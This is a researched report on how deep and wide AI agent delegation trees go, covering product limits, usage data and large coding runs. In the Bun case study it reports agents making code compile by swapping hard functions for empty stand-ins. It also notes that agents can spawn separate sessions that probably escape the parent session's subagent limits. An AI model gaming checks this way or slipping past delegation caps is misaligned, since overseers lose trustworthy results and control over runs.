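# Forecasting the Depth and Width of AI Delegation Hierarchies

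## What is a delegation hierarchy, and how are its depth and width measured?

A delegation hierarchy is the tree that forms when an AI agent hands parts of its work to other agents, which may do the same. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, in which it takes an action with a tool, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and chooses the next action, until it has finished its task. The main agent sits at the top of the tree and takes its task from a person. The agents it starts are subagents. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of delegation, notes that mainstream coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, let a main agent delegate in this way.

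Depth and width describe the size of a delegation hierarchy. Depth is the number of layers of subagents below the main agent, which is at depth 0. Width is the number of subagents running at the same time. Both affect how well people can supervise the agents and how much damage an error or attack can do.

### An audit, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to audit a web application with 60 route handlers, the pieces of code that answer requests to particular addresses. The programmer wants to know which handlers fail to check who is asking before they return data. A language model alone can only produce text. The harness, the software around the model, enforces permissions and supplies the tools for reading files, running commands, and starting other agents.

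Everything the agent reads goes into its context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Sixty handlers, plus the search results and helper files they lead to, would fill much of it, and the agent's work can get worse before the window is full. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to delegation in Codex, calls this problem "context pollution" when noisy output buries the useful information and "context rot" when performance declines as less relevant detail accumulates.

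So the main agent delegates. It writes a message that describes one part of the audit, say ten handlers in one folder, and the harness starts a subagent with a context window of its own. In Claude Code, Anthropic explains, that window normally opens with the subagent's standing instructions, the message from its parent, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code repository. It does not contain the parent's conversation or the files the parent has already read. The subagent then does its reading, possibly a great deal of it, and returns a summary, which is all that enters the main agent's window. Each passing of instructions down or of a report back up is a handoff. Information drops out at both, and that is partly the purpose. (Claude Code also offers a variant, the fork, which starts the subagent with a copy of the parent's whole conversation and so avoids the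 loss on the way down.)

Six subagents with ten handlers each would cover the application. The main agent is the orchestrator, which splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the six reports. If a subagent needs approval for an action, the harness can show the request in the main session and name the subagent. An agent's request for a human decision is called an escalation. A subagent may also delegate. Anthropic's example is a reviewer that starts one verifier for each problem it finds. In the audit, a subagent with four suspicious handlers would start four verifiers, giving the hierarchy a depth of 2.

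Systems differ in whether subagents can delegate further. In *MS-Eval*, Ding and colleagues define the main agent as the only one with delegation tools, so a hierarchy can't go deeper than one layer. Claude Code by default gives the tool to subagents too, down to a depth limit. A measured depth of 1 therefore reflects the set-up in *MS-Eval*, but in Claude Code it usually reflects the agents' choice not to delegate further.

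The orchestrator-worker design is a few years old. In *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song et al., 2023), ChatGPT planned a list of subtasks, picked a model for each from the Hugging Face library, ran those models and wrote up the combined results. Each worker was a single-purpose model, for a job such as detecting objects in a picture, and did not work in a loop, so the system had an orchestrator but no subagents. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal et al., 2024) used agents as workers. Its Orchestrator directed a web browser agent, a file reader, a coder and a terminal that only executed code and contained no language model. The Orchestrator called on them one at a time, as *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) describes, so the depth and width are both 1. Anthropic's 2025 research system followed the same pattern.

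### Four ways to arrange the agents

Agents can divide the same audit in at least four ways. Claude Code, for example, offers all of them. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* compares them by who coordinates the work and whether the workers need to talk to each other.

In the simplest arrangement, described above, the main agent chooses subagents turn by turn. It starts a few, reads their reports, and uses them to decide what to start next. The plan and all the reports take up space in its context window, which limits how much it can coordinate. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives the usual scale as "a few delegated tasks per turn".

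The main agent can instead write a script, a short program that launches the agents. For the audit, the script would start one agent to list the handler files, then one agent per file, and would discard the results of any that failed. The loop and the intermediate results stay in the script, and the main agent receives only the final answer. Anthropic says these runs use dozens to hundreds of agents.

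A script can also add stages without adding layers. If the script sends every finding to a second agent for checking, the audit has two stages, but its depth is still 1 because the script launched all of the agents and none of them launched another. If each reviewer starts its own verifiers instead, the same work is done at depth 2. Two systems may therefore differ in depth only because their programmers put the plan in different places.

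A team has a lead and several peers. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which the teammates are full sessions that can take tasks from a shared list and message one another by name. The programmer can also message any teammate directly. Three teammates on the audit might each look for a different kind of flaw and then try to disprove the others' findings. Teammates cannot start other teammates, but they can start ordinary subagents.

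The fourth arrangement has no lead. A programmer who has one session open on the audit and another on the payments code can let the two exchange messages. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) lists this as a new feature of Claude Code v2.1.224. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes a message as text that one session writes to another. The message doesn't include the sender's history or files, and it never counts as the programmer's consent. Neither session started the other, so each is a main agent at depth 0.

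### Where layers stop describing the structure

Turn-by-turn delegation and scripts usually produce trees, in which each subagent has one parent and returns its results to that parent. Teams and messaging sessions are networks, in which any member may be linked to any other. A tree of n agents has n − 1 links, while a network that links every pair of agents has n(n − 1)/2. With nine agents, the tree has 8 links and the fully linked network has 36. Depth doesn't reflect this difference, since an orchestrator with eight subagents and a lead with eight teammates both have a depth of 1.

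Those links change how information moves. In a tree, a fact that one subagent discovers can reach a sibling only if the orchestrator notices that it matters and passes it on. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a security subagent that finds a login flaw relevant to an architecture subagent's analysis, and warns that critical details often disappear over several such handoffs. In a network, agents can pass both facts and errors to each other directly. They can also get stuck in a loop, in which one agent writes a finding, a second writes a follow-up, the first responds, and the two keep using tokens, the units of text that users pay for, without converging. This can happen through a shared file or database even if the agents never message each other.

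The number of layers in a hierarchy can depend on whether one counts by who started whom or by who reports to whom. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work as an organisation in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, who can message each other and read one another's full record of work. Because the CEO does all the hiring, there is only one layer when counting by who started whom, but a middle layer still emerged. In software-building tasks, "Lead Engineers" rose from about 1% of hires early in training to 11% at the end. In teams with at least three specialists, the others read the lead's record 15 times as often as they read another peer's, and the CEO inspected the lead's record 25 times as often as anyone else's. Counted by who reports to whom, these teams were closer to two layers. Specialists were in contact with only some of their teammates,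 and each additional teammate gave a specialist about a third of a new contact on average, compared with one in a full network.

To find the real structure of such a system, one has to log messages between agents as well as launches. This is also true for some ordinary subagents, because named subagents in Claude Code can message each other.

### Depth, width and total

A third number completes the description of a tree. The total agents per run are all the subagents that start during one task, whether or not they run at the same time. If the main agent starts b subagents, each of them starts b more, and so on down to layer d, then the first layer holds b subagents, the second b², and the whole tree

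b + b² + ... + b^d = b(b^d − 1)/(b − 1), for b greater than 1.

| Subagents per agent (b) | Layers (d) | Sum | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 3 | 3 | 3 + 9 + 27 | 39 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 + 25 + 125 | 155 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 | 3,905 |

Most of the agents are in the bottom layer, 125 of the 155 in the second row. Depth also affects the total much more than b does. Adding a sixth subagent per agent in that row raises the total to 258, while adding a fourth layer instead raises it to 780.

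The formula gives the size of a full tree, but real trees may not be full. If each agent that delegates starts five subagents, but only one subagent in five delegates, each of the three layers holds about five subagents, and the total is about 15 instead of 155. A forecast of depth is therefore little help in estimating the total without some idea of how often subagents delegate.

Width counts all the subagents running at the same time anywhere in the hierarchy, whereas b counts only the children of one agent. If all 155 subagents in the tree ran at once, its width would be 155. Ding and colleagues call a batch of subagents that run together a "wave", and their worked example has nine subagents in three waves. The width in that example is the size of the largest wave, which must be at least three.

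A limit on width does not limit the total number of agents, because they can run at different times. As of late November 2026, Claude Code's defaults allowed three layers of subagents and 20 running at once, with no limit on the total over a session. A tree of 155 subagents fits within those limits, even if a parent waiting for its children still counts as running. The main agent starts its five subagents, and each of these starts one in the second layer. Each second-layer subagent then starts two in the third layer, which brings the number running to 20. As subagents finish, others start in their place until all 155 have run, with no more than 20 running at any time.

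However, the hierarchy may well end up with fewer than 155 subagents if too many try to launch at once. If all five first-layer subagents immediately try to start five more each, the harness blocks every launch after the fifteenth and returns an error message with an instruction not to retry.

### Cap, default and realised use

A statement about the depth or width of delegation can refer to a cap, a default or realised use. A cap is the largest depth, width or total that a product permits. A default is the limit that applies when the user changes no setting. Realised use is the depth, width and total that occur in practice. The three can differ widely, as they do in Claude Code's scripted workflows. These workflows are capped at 1,000 agents per run and default to at most 16 agents at once, which users of v2.1.269 or later can raise to 256. Since v2.1.219, Claude also receives advice on how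 many agents to aim for when it writes a script, by default fewer than ten on most plans. The advice is not binding, but it probably affects the size of an ordinary run more than the cap does.

Caps, defaults and use can change independently. A company can raise a cap from three layers to ten in an afternoon without any user's hierarchy getting deeper. Use can also grow greatly while the cap stays the same. The prediction that agents will delegate five layers deep by 2028 could therefore be true of caps but false of defaults and use.

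A forecast also has to specify which runs it concerns, because the typical run and the largest run differ so much in size. Ding and colleagues judged that the main agent was efficient enough alone in 77 of their 166 workplace benchmark tasks, so the sensible number of subagents for nearly half of them is zero, though this doesn't show what users actually do. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents concurrently in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mean is a poor summary of such a wide range. If 99 runs have two subagents each and one run has 10,000, the mean is about 102, which is far from the size of any of the runs. Planning the supervision of everyday work requires the median, which is 2 in this example, while preparing for the worst possible incident requires the maximum.

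## How deep and wide do current products allow delegation to go?

During 2026, makers of agent products raised the maximum widths they publish but kept their defaults low. Depth both rose and fell. In Claude Code, the default depth went from one layer to five, back to one, and then to three within seven weeks.

The table gives the latest dated value for each limit. Many of these values are settings that users can change.

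| Product | Limit | Value | As of |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, ordinary subagents | Depth | 3 by default, adjustable, no stated maximum | 29 November 2026 |
| Claude Code, ordinary subagents | Width | 20 by default, adjustable to any positive whole number | 29 November 2026 |
| Claude Code, ordinary subagents | Total per session | No limit | 29 November 2026 |
| Claude Code, scripted workflows | Width | 16 by default, adjustable from 1 to 256 | 25 October 2026 |
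| Claude Code, scripted workflows | Total per run | 1,000 | 25 October 2026 |
| OpenAI Codex | Depth | 1 by default | June 2026 |
| OpenAI Codex | Width | 6 threads by default | June 2026 |
| Kimi Agent Swarm, with the K3 model | Number of subagents | Up to 300 | August 2026 |

The rows are not all comparable. Codex's 6 is the default, while Kimi's 300 is the maximum the product permits, so we can't conclude that a typical Kimi task uses 50 times as many agents as a typical Codex task.

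### Claude Code's limits since June 2026

Until June 2026, a Claude Code subagent could not start subagents of its own. Anthropic (2026) lists the change in the product's changelog under v2.1.172, dated 10 June, which let subagents nest up to five levels deep. In its digest for the same week, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had set the limit at five "to prevent runaway concurrent trees".

A five-layer limit is weak protection against that. The five-layer tree calculated earlier has 3,905 subagents, and Claude Code did not yet limit how many could run at once. On 1 July, Anthropic also made subagents run in the background by default, so the main agent could start more while earlier ones were still working.

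On 17 July, Anthropic limited each session to 200 subagents by default, "to stop runaway delegation loops". Users could change the limit, or reset the count by clearing the conversation.

Two days later, v2.1.215 instructed Claude to start subagents only if the user asked for them or named a type of agent, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), a release summary from a site that tracks software updates. A request to be "thorough", or a task with several parts, was no longer enough. Claude was also told to do small subtasks itself and not to start a subagent just to double-check work that the main agent could handle. These instructions set no numerical limit and the model can depart from them, but they apply to every task, whereas a limit of 200 matters only in unusually large sessions.

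On 21 July, v2.1.217 brought two firmer limits. By default, no more than 20 subagents could run at once, and subagents could no longer start others unless the user turned nesting on. Anthropic said the limit of 20 was meant to stop a single message from launching an unbounded number of background agents, but it gave no reason for turning nesting off. In *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026), the IT company Classmethod labelled the second change "breaking", meaning that it could stop existing set-ups from working.

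Users could raise both limits through environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from the system it runs on. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026) reports that Claude's new instructions were to do the work itself or ask the user to raise the setting when it reached a limit. Reaching a limit can therefore leave a person to decide whether the hierarchy should grow.

Nesting stayed off by default for three days, until v2.1.219 set the default depth to three on 24 July. On 7 August, Anthropic removed the limit of 200 subagents per session.

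The table shows how each change affected an example tree in which every agent that can delegate starts five subagents. The last column gives the largest number of subagents that could run in that tree over a whole session under the default settings at the time.

| From | Default depth | Default width | Total per session | Subagents in the example |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Before 10 June | 1 | No limit | No limit | 5 |
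| 10 June (v2.1.172) | 5 | No limit | No limit | 3,905 |
| 17 July | 5 | No limit | 200 | 200 |
| 21 July (v2.1.217) | 1 | 20 | 200 | 5 |
| 24 July (v2.1.219) | 3 | 20 | 200 | 155 |
| 7 August | 3 | 20 | No limit | 155 |

The last two rows differ only for longer sessions. Under the limit of 200, a second tree of the same size would have stopped after 45 subagents. Since 7 August, the second tree and later ones can finish.

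Anthropic did not explain why it turned nesting back on so soon. One plausible reason is that the limit of 20 subagents running at once had already addressed the original worry about runaway concurrent trees. Under that limit, extra layers make a task longer and more expensive, but they can't produce thousands of simultaneous agents. The same release made the new Claude Opus 5 the default Opus model. Anthropic may have judged that it delegated more sensibly, though nothing in the changelog connects the two changes.

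The reason for dropping the limit of 200 is clearer, since Anthropic noted that long-running sessions would no longer refuse new agents. A session total cannot distinguish a loop that starts 200 subagents in ten minutes from ordinary work that reaches 200 over a week. A limit on width restricts the loop without blocking the long session.

Anthropic changed the depth, width or total for ordinary subagents five times from 10 June to 7 August. The changelog lists no change to the default depth after 24 July, and Anthropic's documentation of 29 November still gives the same limits as on 7 August. A single reading can be misleading, because the default depth was 1 on 22 July and 3 on 25 July.

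Not everyone runs the newest version, either. Since 4 June, organisations have been able to set a minimum and a maximum version of Claude Code for their staff. A company that set the maximum at v2.1.218 would still have nesting off by default.

### How firm the limits are

Claude Code enforces its depth limit by removing the tool that starts subagents. A subagent in the third layer normally does not have this tool, so it does all of its assigned work itself and returns one summary. A log of such a session would therefore show a depth of 3, but not whether the lowest subagents would have delegated further if they could. A fork, which copies its parent's conversation, keeps the tool but gets an error if it tries to use it at the limit.

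Users can set the number of layers allowed below the main conversation. A value of 1 turns nesting off, and Anthropic does not state a maximum. Before v2.1.217, five layers was both the default and the maximum. That release cut the default to one layer but also let users choose their own depth, so the default and the cap changed separately.

A programmer can also stop one kind of subagent, such as a code reviewer, from delegating while others still can, by leaving the delegation tool out of its definition. A main agent's definition can list the types of subagent it may start, but Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's definition.

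Claude Code's limit of 20 subagents running at once blocks new launches with the delegation tool, but other actions can take the count higher. Claude Code doesn't check the limit when it resumes a subagent, so if 20 are running and Claude resumes five that had already finished, 25 will be running. A fork that the user starts by hand also takes up a slot, but the limit never blocks it.

Agents in scripted workflows and members of agent teams do not count towards the 20, because they have their own limits. A session with 20 ordinary subagents and one workflow at its default width could have 36 agents working below the main one, or 276 with the workflow set to its maximum.

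One command turns on ultracode, a setting that lifts the limit of 20 on ordinary subagents while it is on. Claude then plans a workflow for every substantial task in the session without being asked. Claude Code also stops warning about large workflows and, in the permission mode where an automatic classifier reviews actions, stops asking the user to approve the first workflow. Anthropic's reason is that a user who turns on ultracode has already agreed to large runs.

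Ultracode has also become easier to leave on. It originally forced the model to work at a high effort level, which uses more tokens. On 28 September, Anthropic made it a separate switch that works at any effort level, and users can set every session to start with it on. An administrator can't disable ultracode without turning off workflows entirely.

All these limits apply within one session, and a person can have many sessions open. An agent may also be able to open a new session, because agents can run commands and Claude Code can run from the command line. Anthropic says that since 3 November, a Claude Code process started this way inside another session has had its own session ID, unless a setting on certain self-hosted machines restores the old behaviour. Such a process probably does not count toward the parent session's limits on layers and subagents, although the documentation of those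 limits does not address this case.

### Scripted workflows

Scripted workflows allow much larger numbers. Anthropic introduced them on 28 May 2026, two weeks before nesting. Workflows can't be nested, because Claude Code doesn't give any subagent the tool that starts them.

Anthropic says the default width of 16, which is lower on computers with few processors, "bounds local resource use". The language model runs on Anthropic's or a cloud provider's servers, but the agents usually run commands, such as those that compile a program or run its tests, on the user's machine. Running too many at once would slow the machine down.

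Some tasks put little load on that machine because the agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. Anthropic made the limit adjustable to suit such tasks on 11 September, in v2.1.269.

The limit of 1,000 agents per run is meant to prevent runaway loops. A higher width lets a run reach that total sooner. Suppose a workflow needs 1,000 agents and each takes five minutes. Running 16 at a time takes 63 rounds, or about five and a quarter hours, while running 256 at a time takes four rounds, or 20 minutes. Both runs use the same number of agents and cost about the same, but a person watching the faster one has far less time to notice a mistake and stop the run.

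The limit of 1,000 agents per run can also force a script to divide the work differently. A script can pass up to 4,096 items to a single command that processes them in parallel. If each item were a file that needed its own agent, the run would reach the limit with more than 3,000 files left. To cover all 4,096 files in one run, the script would have to give some agents at least five files each.

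One request can still use more than 1,000 agents. With ultracode on, Claude may run one workflow to understand the code, another to change it and a third to check the result. Each workflow has its own limit of 1,000 agents, so the three together could use 3,000.

Most workflows should be far smaller than this, because Claude gets advice about size when it writes the script. The user can choose between four settings:

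- small, for fewer than 5 agents
- medium, for fewer than 10
- large, for fewer than 50
- unrestricted, which leaves the number to Claude

Anthropic added the setting on 6 July with no restriction by default. On 24 July, in v2.1.219, it made medium the default, which then meant fewer than 15 agents. On 14 September it lowered medium to fewer than 10 and made small the default on Pro plans. The setting is advisory, and a prompt that clearly calls for a bigger workflow overrides it.

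On 11 September, the largest permitted width rose from 16 to 256, but on 14 September the recommended total number of agents for an ordinary workflow fell by a third. The higher cap helps the few users who know they need hundreds of agents at once, while the lower guideline saves everyone else from paying for agents that add little.

Claude Code also warns the user when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens. If the user has chosen a size setting, its number replaces the 25-agent threshold. The warning shows where to stop the run, but the run continues unless the user stops it.

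Anthropic has cut back some of the features that start subagents automatically. On 22 July, Claude stopped launching the built-in research workflow by itself. On 17 September, Anthropic simplified the code review command for models without specially tuned settings, which now run a shorter review within one agent "instead of spawning many review subagents". These changes leave the caps as they were but reduce the number of agents that users get without asking. The caps are therefore a poor guide to how much delegation actually takes place.

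Scripts are also spreading to Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for developers who want to run agents without maintaining the system that runs them. On 22 October, Anthropic updated the instructions that Claude Code follows when it builds a team of agents for that service. Claude now uses dynamic workflows by default, rather than setting up a coordinator agent to direct the others, as it did before. Anthropic published no new figures for depth or width with the update, but the change suggests that growth there will come more from scripts that launch many agents than from agents that delegate through several layers.

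### Codex and Kimi

OpenAI's defaults for Codex are lower than Anthropic's. In June 2026, the Codex documentation listed a default of six agent threads open at once and a depth of 1. The six subagents in the audit described earlier could all run at once under these defaults, but a seventh would have to wait for a free thread.

OpenAI advises users to leave the depth at 1 unless they specifically need subagents to delegate. With more layers, each subagent can repeat a broadly worded instruction to delegate, which uses more tokens, takes longer and puts more load on the user's computer. The limit on threads does not prevent this, since a deep tree can run one part at a time.

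The two companies give similar reasons for these numbers. They want to avoid runaway loops, unexpected costs and overloaded computers. Neither says it chose the numbers because a person can follow only so many agents. Anthropic's default of 20 therefore shouldn't be read as its estimate of how many subagents someone can supervise, and a future increase wouldn't show that supervision had improved, since cheaper models or faster computers could also justify it.

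The Chinese company Moonshot AI built Kimi's Agent Swarm for width from the start. Its orchestrator learns through training when to split a task and how many subagents to create. Moonshot advertised a maximum of 100 subagents with the K2.5 model in January 2026, and 300 with K2.6 in April and K3 in August.

This is the clearest case of a fast-rising cap, but the series is short. The cap tripled from K2.5 to K2.6. If it had tripled again, K3 would have allowed 900 subagents instead of 300. A new model generation doesn't necessarily raise the cap, so a forecast based on product caps has to allow for long periods without an increase.

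## How much delegation actually takes place?

No one has published representative figures for what share of agent sessions use subagents, how many they start, or how many levels deep the delegation goes. The available evidence comes from telemetry (usage data that software sends back to its maker), public code repositories, and accounts by people who ran the agents. It suggests that most sessions involve little or no delegation, while the largest documented runs use hundreds of agents at once.

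### Ordinary sessions

The largest dataset is from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.5 million US sessions by 3.2 million users in the first week of June 2026, all in the code editors Visual Studio and VS Code. The median session had three user requests and 15 calls to the language model, and lasted 4.2 minutes.

The published figures show how often model calls overlapped, as they would if several agents were working at once, but do not include the number of subagents. Among requests that needed more than one call, 63% had some overlap, though it was usually slight. For requests with overlap, the median concurrency was 1.15 and the 90th percentile was 1.4. If these are averages over the time a request took, 1.15 could mean that two calls overlapped for 15% of that time.

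Model calls took up most of the agents' active time, so five subagents working through most of a request would have raised concurrency far above 1.4. Sustained wide delegation must therefore have been uncommon in Copilot that week. Subagents may still have run one after another, and the figures don't measure depth.

Tool-call data also suggest that agents rarely start several subagents at once. An agent starts a subagent with a tool call, so starting several together would often mean making several calls in one batch. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (2026), a summary of the Copilot study, reports that 93% of batches contained a single call and that the median parallel batch contained two. The calls could be to any tool, such as file search, so batches that started several subagents were even rarer than parallel batches.

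Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* (undated) used 30 days of telemetry to count how many Claude Code sessions each user had active at the same time. About 84% of users never had more than two, 11.4% peaked at three, and 4.7% reached four or more. Only 6.1% of all active time involved more than one session. However, Jellyfish could not see subagents within a session, so a user running a 16-agent workflow in one session would have counted as having one agent.

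Data on subagents per session is available for only one project. *Codified Context* (2026) describes 283 sessions over 70 days on a complex codebase, in which people wrote 2,801 prompts and 1,197 agents were launched. That is a mean of 4.2 launches per session, or about four for every ten prompts. The project probably delegated more than most because it had its own specialist subagents, which accounted for 57% of the launches the study could classify. The mean also doesn't show how many sessions had no subagents.

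Developers often store a project's subagent definitions with its code, so public repositories show what delegation they have prepared for. In a sample from June 2026, *I analyzed 2,500 public Claude Code repos* found that 25% of the repositories defined a subagent, while 85% had a file of general instructions for Claude. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found 450 definitions in 131 repositories, with a median of two per repository and a maximum of 17. These numbers are a weak guide to how much subagents are used, because built-in subagents need no definition, some defined subagents may never run, and an agent can launch others hundreds of times.

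Product instructions probably matter more. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), a November study, notes that Codex forbids subagents unless the prompt permits them. In that set-up, a user who doesn't know to ask for subagents gets none, even though the default settings allow six threads. Claude Code adopted a similar instruction in July, as described earlier.

GitHub also changed the command-line version of Copilot to delegate more selectively. In a test on live users, subagents' average model time per user fell by 12%, and GitHub found no loss of quality. It then applied the change to everyone. GitHub published only the percentage changes, so the starting level is unknown.

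Two products can use the same number of subagents and still differ in width. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that three coding agents differed in when they started subagents and how long those subagents overlapped. Codex can launch a subagent as soon as it has written one assignment and then plan the rest, while Kimi Code's swarm tool makes the main agent wait for the whole batch to finish.

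### The largest documented runs

Three coding projects from the first half of 2026 have detailed public accounts. Only the web browser project clearly had more than one layer of subagents.

| Project | Agents at once, at peak | Duration | Reported cost | Code produced | Depth |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Bun, translated from Zig to Rust | About 64 | 11 days | About $165,000 | About 1 million lines added | 1 |
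| Cursor's web browser | About 2,000 across several machines | About a week | Trillions of tokens, no price given | Over 1 million lines | At least 2 |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | 100,000 lines | 0 |

#### Bun

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026, mainly to prevent memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 scripted workflows in Claude Code. In a typical loop, one agent wrote or fixed code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each.

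The scripts launched all the agents, so the depth was 1. Sumner did the work that a higher layer of agents might otherwise have done, watching the workflows for most of the 11 days and having Claude change the loops when something went wrong. About two minutes into the translation of 1,448 files, agents began to interfere with one another's unsaved work, so Sumner had the script forbid the commands that caused this. When agents later got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, Sumner gave the reviewers a stricter rule.

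Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports "hundreds of agents working in parallel" and roughly 750,000 lines of Rust, while Sumner reports 64 agents at a time and 1,009,272 added lines. The two line counts may cover different things, since Bun had about 780,000 lines of Rust by July. "Hundreds" would understate the total number of agents if each of the 1,448 files had its own four, because the translation stage alone would then have used 5,792.

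The evidence of quality is better than for most large runs, because Bun already had more than 57,000 tests on each major platform that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Sumner reports that all of them passed before the merge, with none skipped or deleted. The new version was in use by the summer. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

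The tests still missed 19 regressions, or things that worked before the change and broke after it. The team has fixed those it knows of. It's harder to judge how many remain, or how easily people can maintain a million lines of agent-written code. The security reviews Sumner describes used Anthropic's own tool. Sumner's account is also not independent, because Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release Anthropic model.

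#### Cursor's web browser

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, tried several structures before it found one that could coordinate hundreds of agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first attempt in which all agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, and twenty agents spent so long waiting for the lock that they got only as much done as two or three. The agents also avoided difficult tasks, because none of them was responsible for the whole project.

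The final system in Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* was a hierarchy in which a root planner divided up the project and could hand parts of it to subplanners, which could create subplanners of their own. Workers carried out individual tasks and reported to the planner that had requested them. A root planner with one layer of subplanners and their workers has a depth of 2, and each further layer of subplanners adds one. Lin does not report the greatest depth reached.

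*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with the engineer, reports that each machine had its own harness and instructions and ran about 300 agents. The peak of 2,000 agents was therefore spread over roughly seven separate hierarchies, each about 300 agents wide. A screen from one hierarchy, recorded after almost 46 hours, showed nine planners and 111 tasks in progress, or about 12 tasks per planner.

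Once a run started, people could stop it but not steer it. The resulting browser, which Cursor never intended for real use, could display Wikipedia and CNN, somewhat slowly and with JavaScript turned off. Cursor let agents save code that did not compile, because requiring every change to be correct had slowed the whole system. Lin says the error rate stayed small and steady. The experiment is good evidence that a hierarchy can keep hundreds of agents working on one codebase, but weak evidence about whether the result would be fit to release. Another run converted Cursor's own product from one interface library to another over three weeks, and Lin wrote that the result passed early checks but still needed careful review.

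The number of agents or commits (saved sets of changes) can also be a misleading measure of useful work. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a later experiment in which Cursor had old and new versions of its system rebuild the database program SQLite. During two hours of one comparison, the old version made 68,000 commits, roughly 70 times the new version's count, but also produced over 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes. One file had conflicting changes from 1,173 agents in that run. Cursor had to pause the old version, while the new one passed 80% of the tests within four hours.

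#### Anthropic's C compiler

Early in 2026, Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the project took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, or about 125 per agent.

Carlini's 16 agents had no orchestrator. A simple loop started a new session whenever one ended, and each agent chose its own next task and claimed it by creating a small file. By the definitions used here, all 16 were main agents at depth 0, so they did not form a delegation hierarchy. A shared lock had severely slowed Cursor's flat group, but Carlini's agents used a separate file for each task, and the version-control system made an agent choose a different task if another agent had already claimed its first choice.

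That worked while there were many independent tests to fix. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini had to build a new test system that gave them different parts of the kernel to debug.

The finished compiler could build Linux and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini also reports several weaknesses. The compiler relied on an existing one, GCC, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker were still buggy. The programs it produced were slower than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Anyone can inspect the code, but the tests don't show that the compiler is reliable enough to replace an established one.

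### Heavy users in autumn 2026

Three dated accounts give some idea of heavy use outside such showcase projects. They are anecdotes, and their figures come from the people involved.

*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a one-person Mac software company as of 28 October. A top orchestrator routes new tasks and sends Groth a daily summary. Below it, a separate orchestrator handles each product or area of work. Below those, each "owner" agent is responsible for one result, such as a bug fix. The hierarchy has a depth of at least 2 if depth is counted by who reports to whom. But the agents run as separate sessions that message each other, so each counts as a main agent at depth 0.

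Groth's repositories received 5,001 commits in two weeks. One product accounted for 2,028 of these, compared with 363 from January to early September. Output probably increased less than the number of commits, because Groth used to work for a day or more before committing anything.

*Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window* (Zehentleitner, 18 October 2026) describes building a document-analysis application with a head agent and six builders, again in separate sessions. The project took 78 hours from first commit to handover, including nights, and 138.5 hours of recorded agent activity, so on average fewer than two of the seven agents were active at once. Zehentleitner spent 20 to 24 hours on planning, decisions and testing, and found faults that the automated tests had missed, such as a chart built from sources the user had deselected.

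Other heavy users of agents delegate less. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 20 November 2026) contains notes from an event for such users. David Cramer, a co-founder of the software company Sentry, advised against giving agents separate roles. Sentry's agent, Junior, works from a single set of instructions and has become the company's largest contributor by number of commits. Clement Pang, whose system Intent coordinates large numbers of agents, said that Intent now makes delegation optional and the model decides when to use it.

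### How the evidence is biased

The published cases show more delegation than is typical. Anthropic and Cursor sell coding agents and have a commercial reason to publicise their most impressive runs. Early adopters also write about their use more than other users do, and someone who tried a team of agents and went back to one has less reason to write about it. The speakers at the event Wroblewski attended were there because they push agents to their limits.

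Telemetry has the opposite problem, because it can miss large hierarchies. Groth's agents would look like a person with many sessions open, and a program that counts only subagents would find none. Jellyfish counted sessions but not the subagents within them. Measuring the whole hierarchy would require linking sessions, their subagents, and the messages between sessions.

Companies that provide models may not be able to measure the delegation hierarchies their customers build. Anthropic says it can't reliably group separate API requests into sessions, so it can't reconstruct the hierarchies that customers build with their own software. It should be able to count subagents in Claude Code, where it controls the harness, but it has not published a distribution of depth or width.

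Agent use inside AI laboratories is even harder to assess. Outsiders know that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem because the agents produced a famous proof. A laboratory has much less reason to announce a run of similar size that did routine work or failed.

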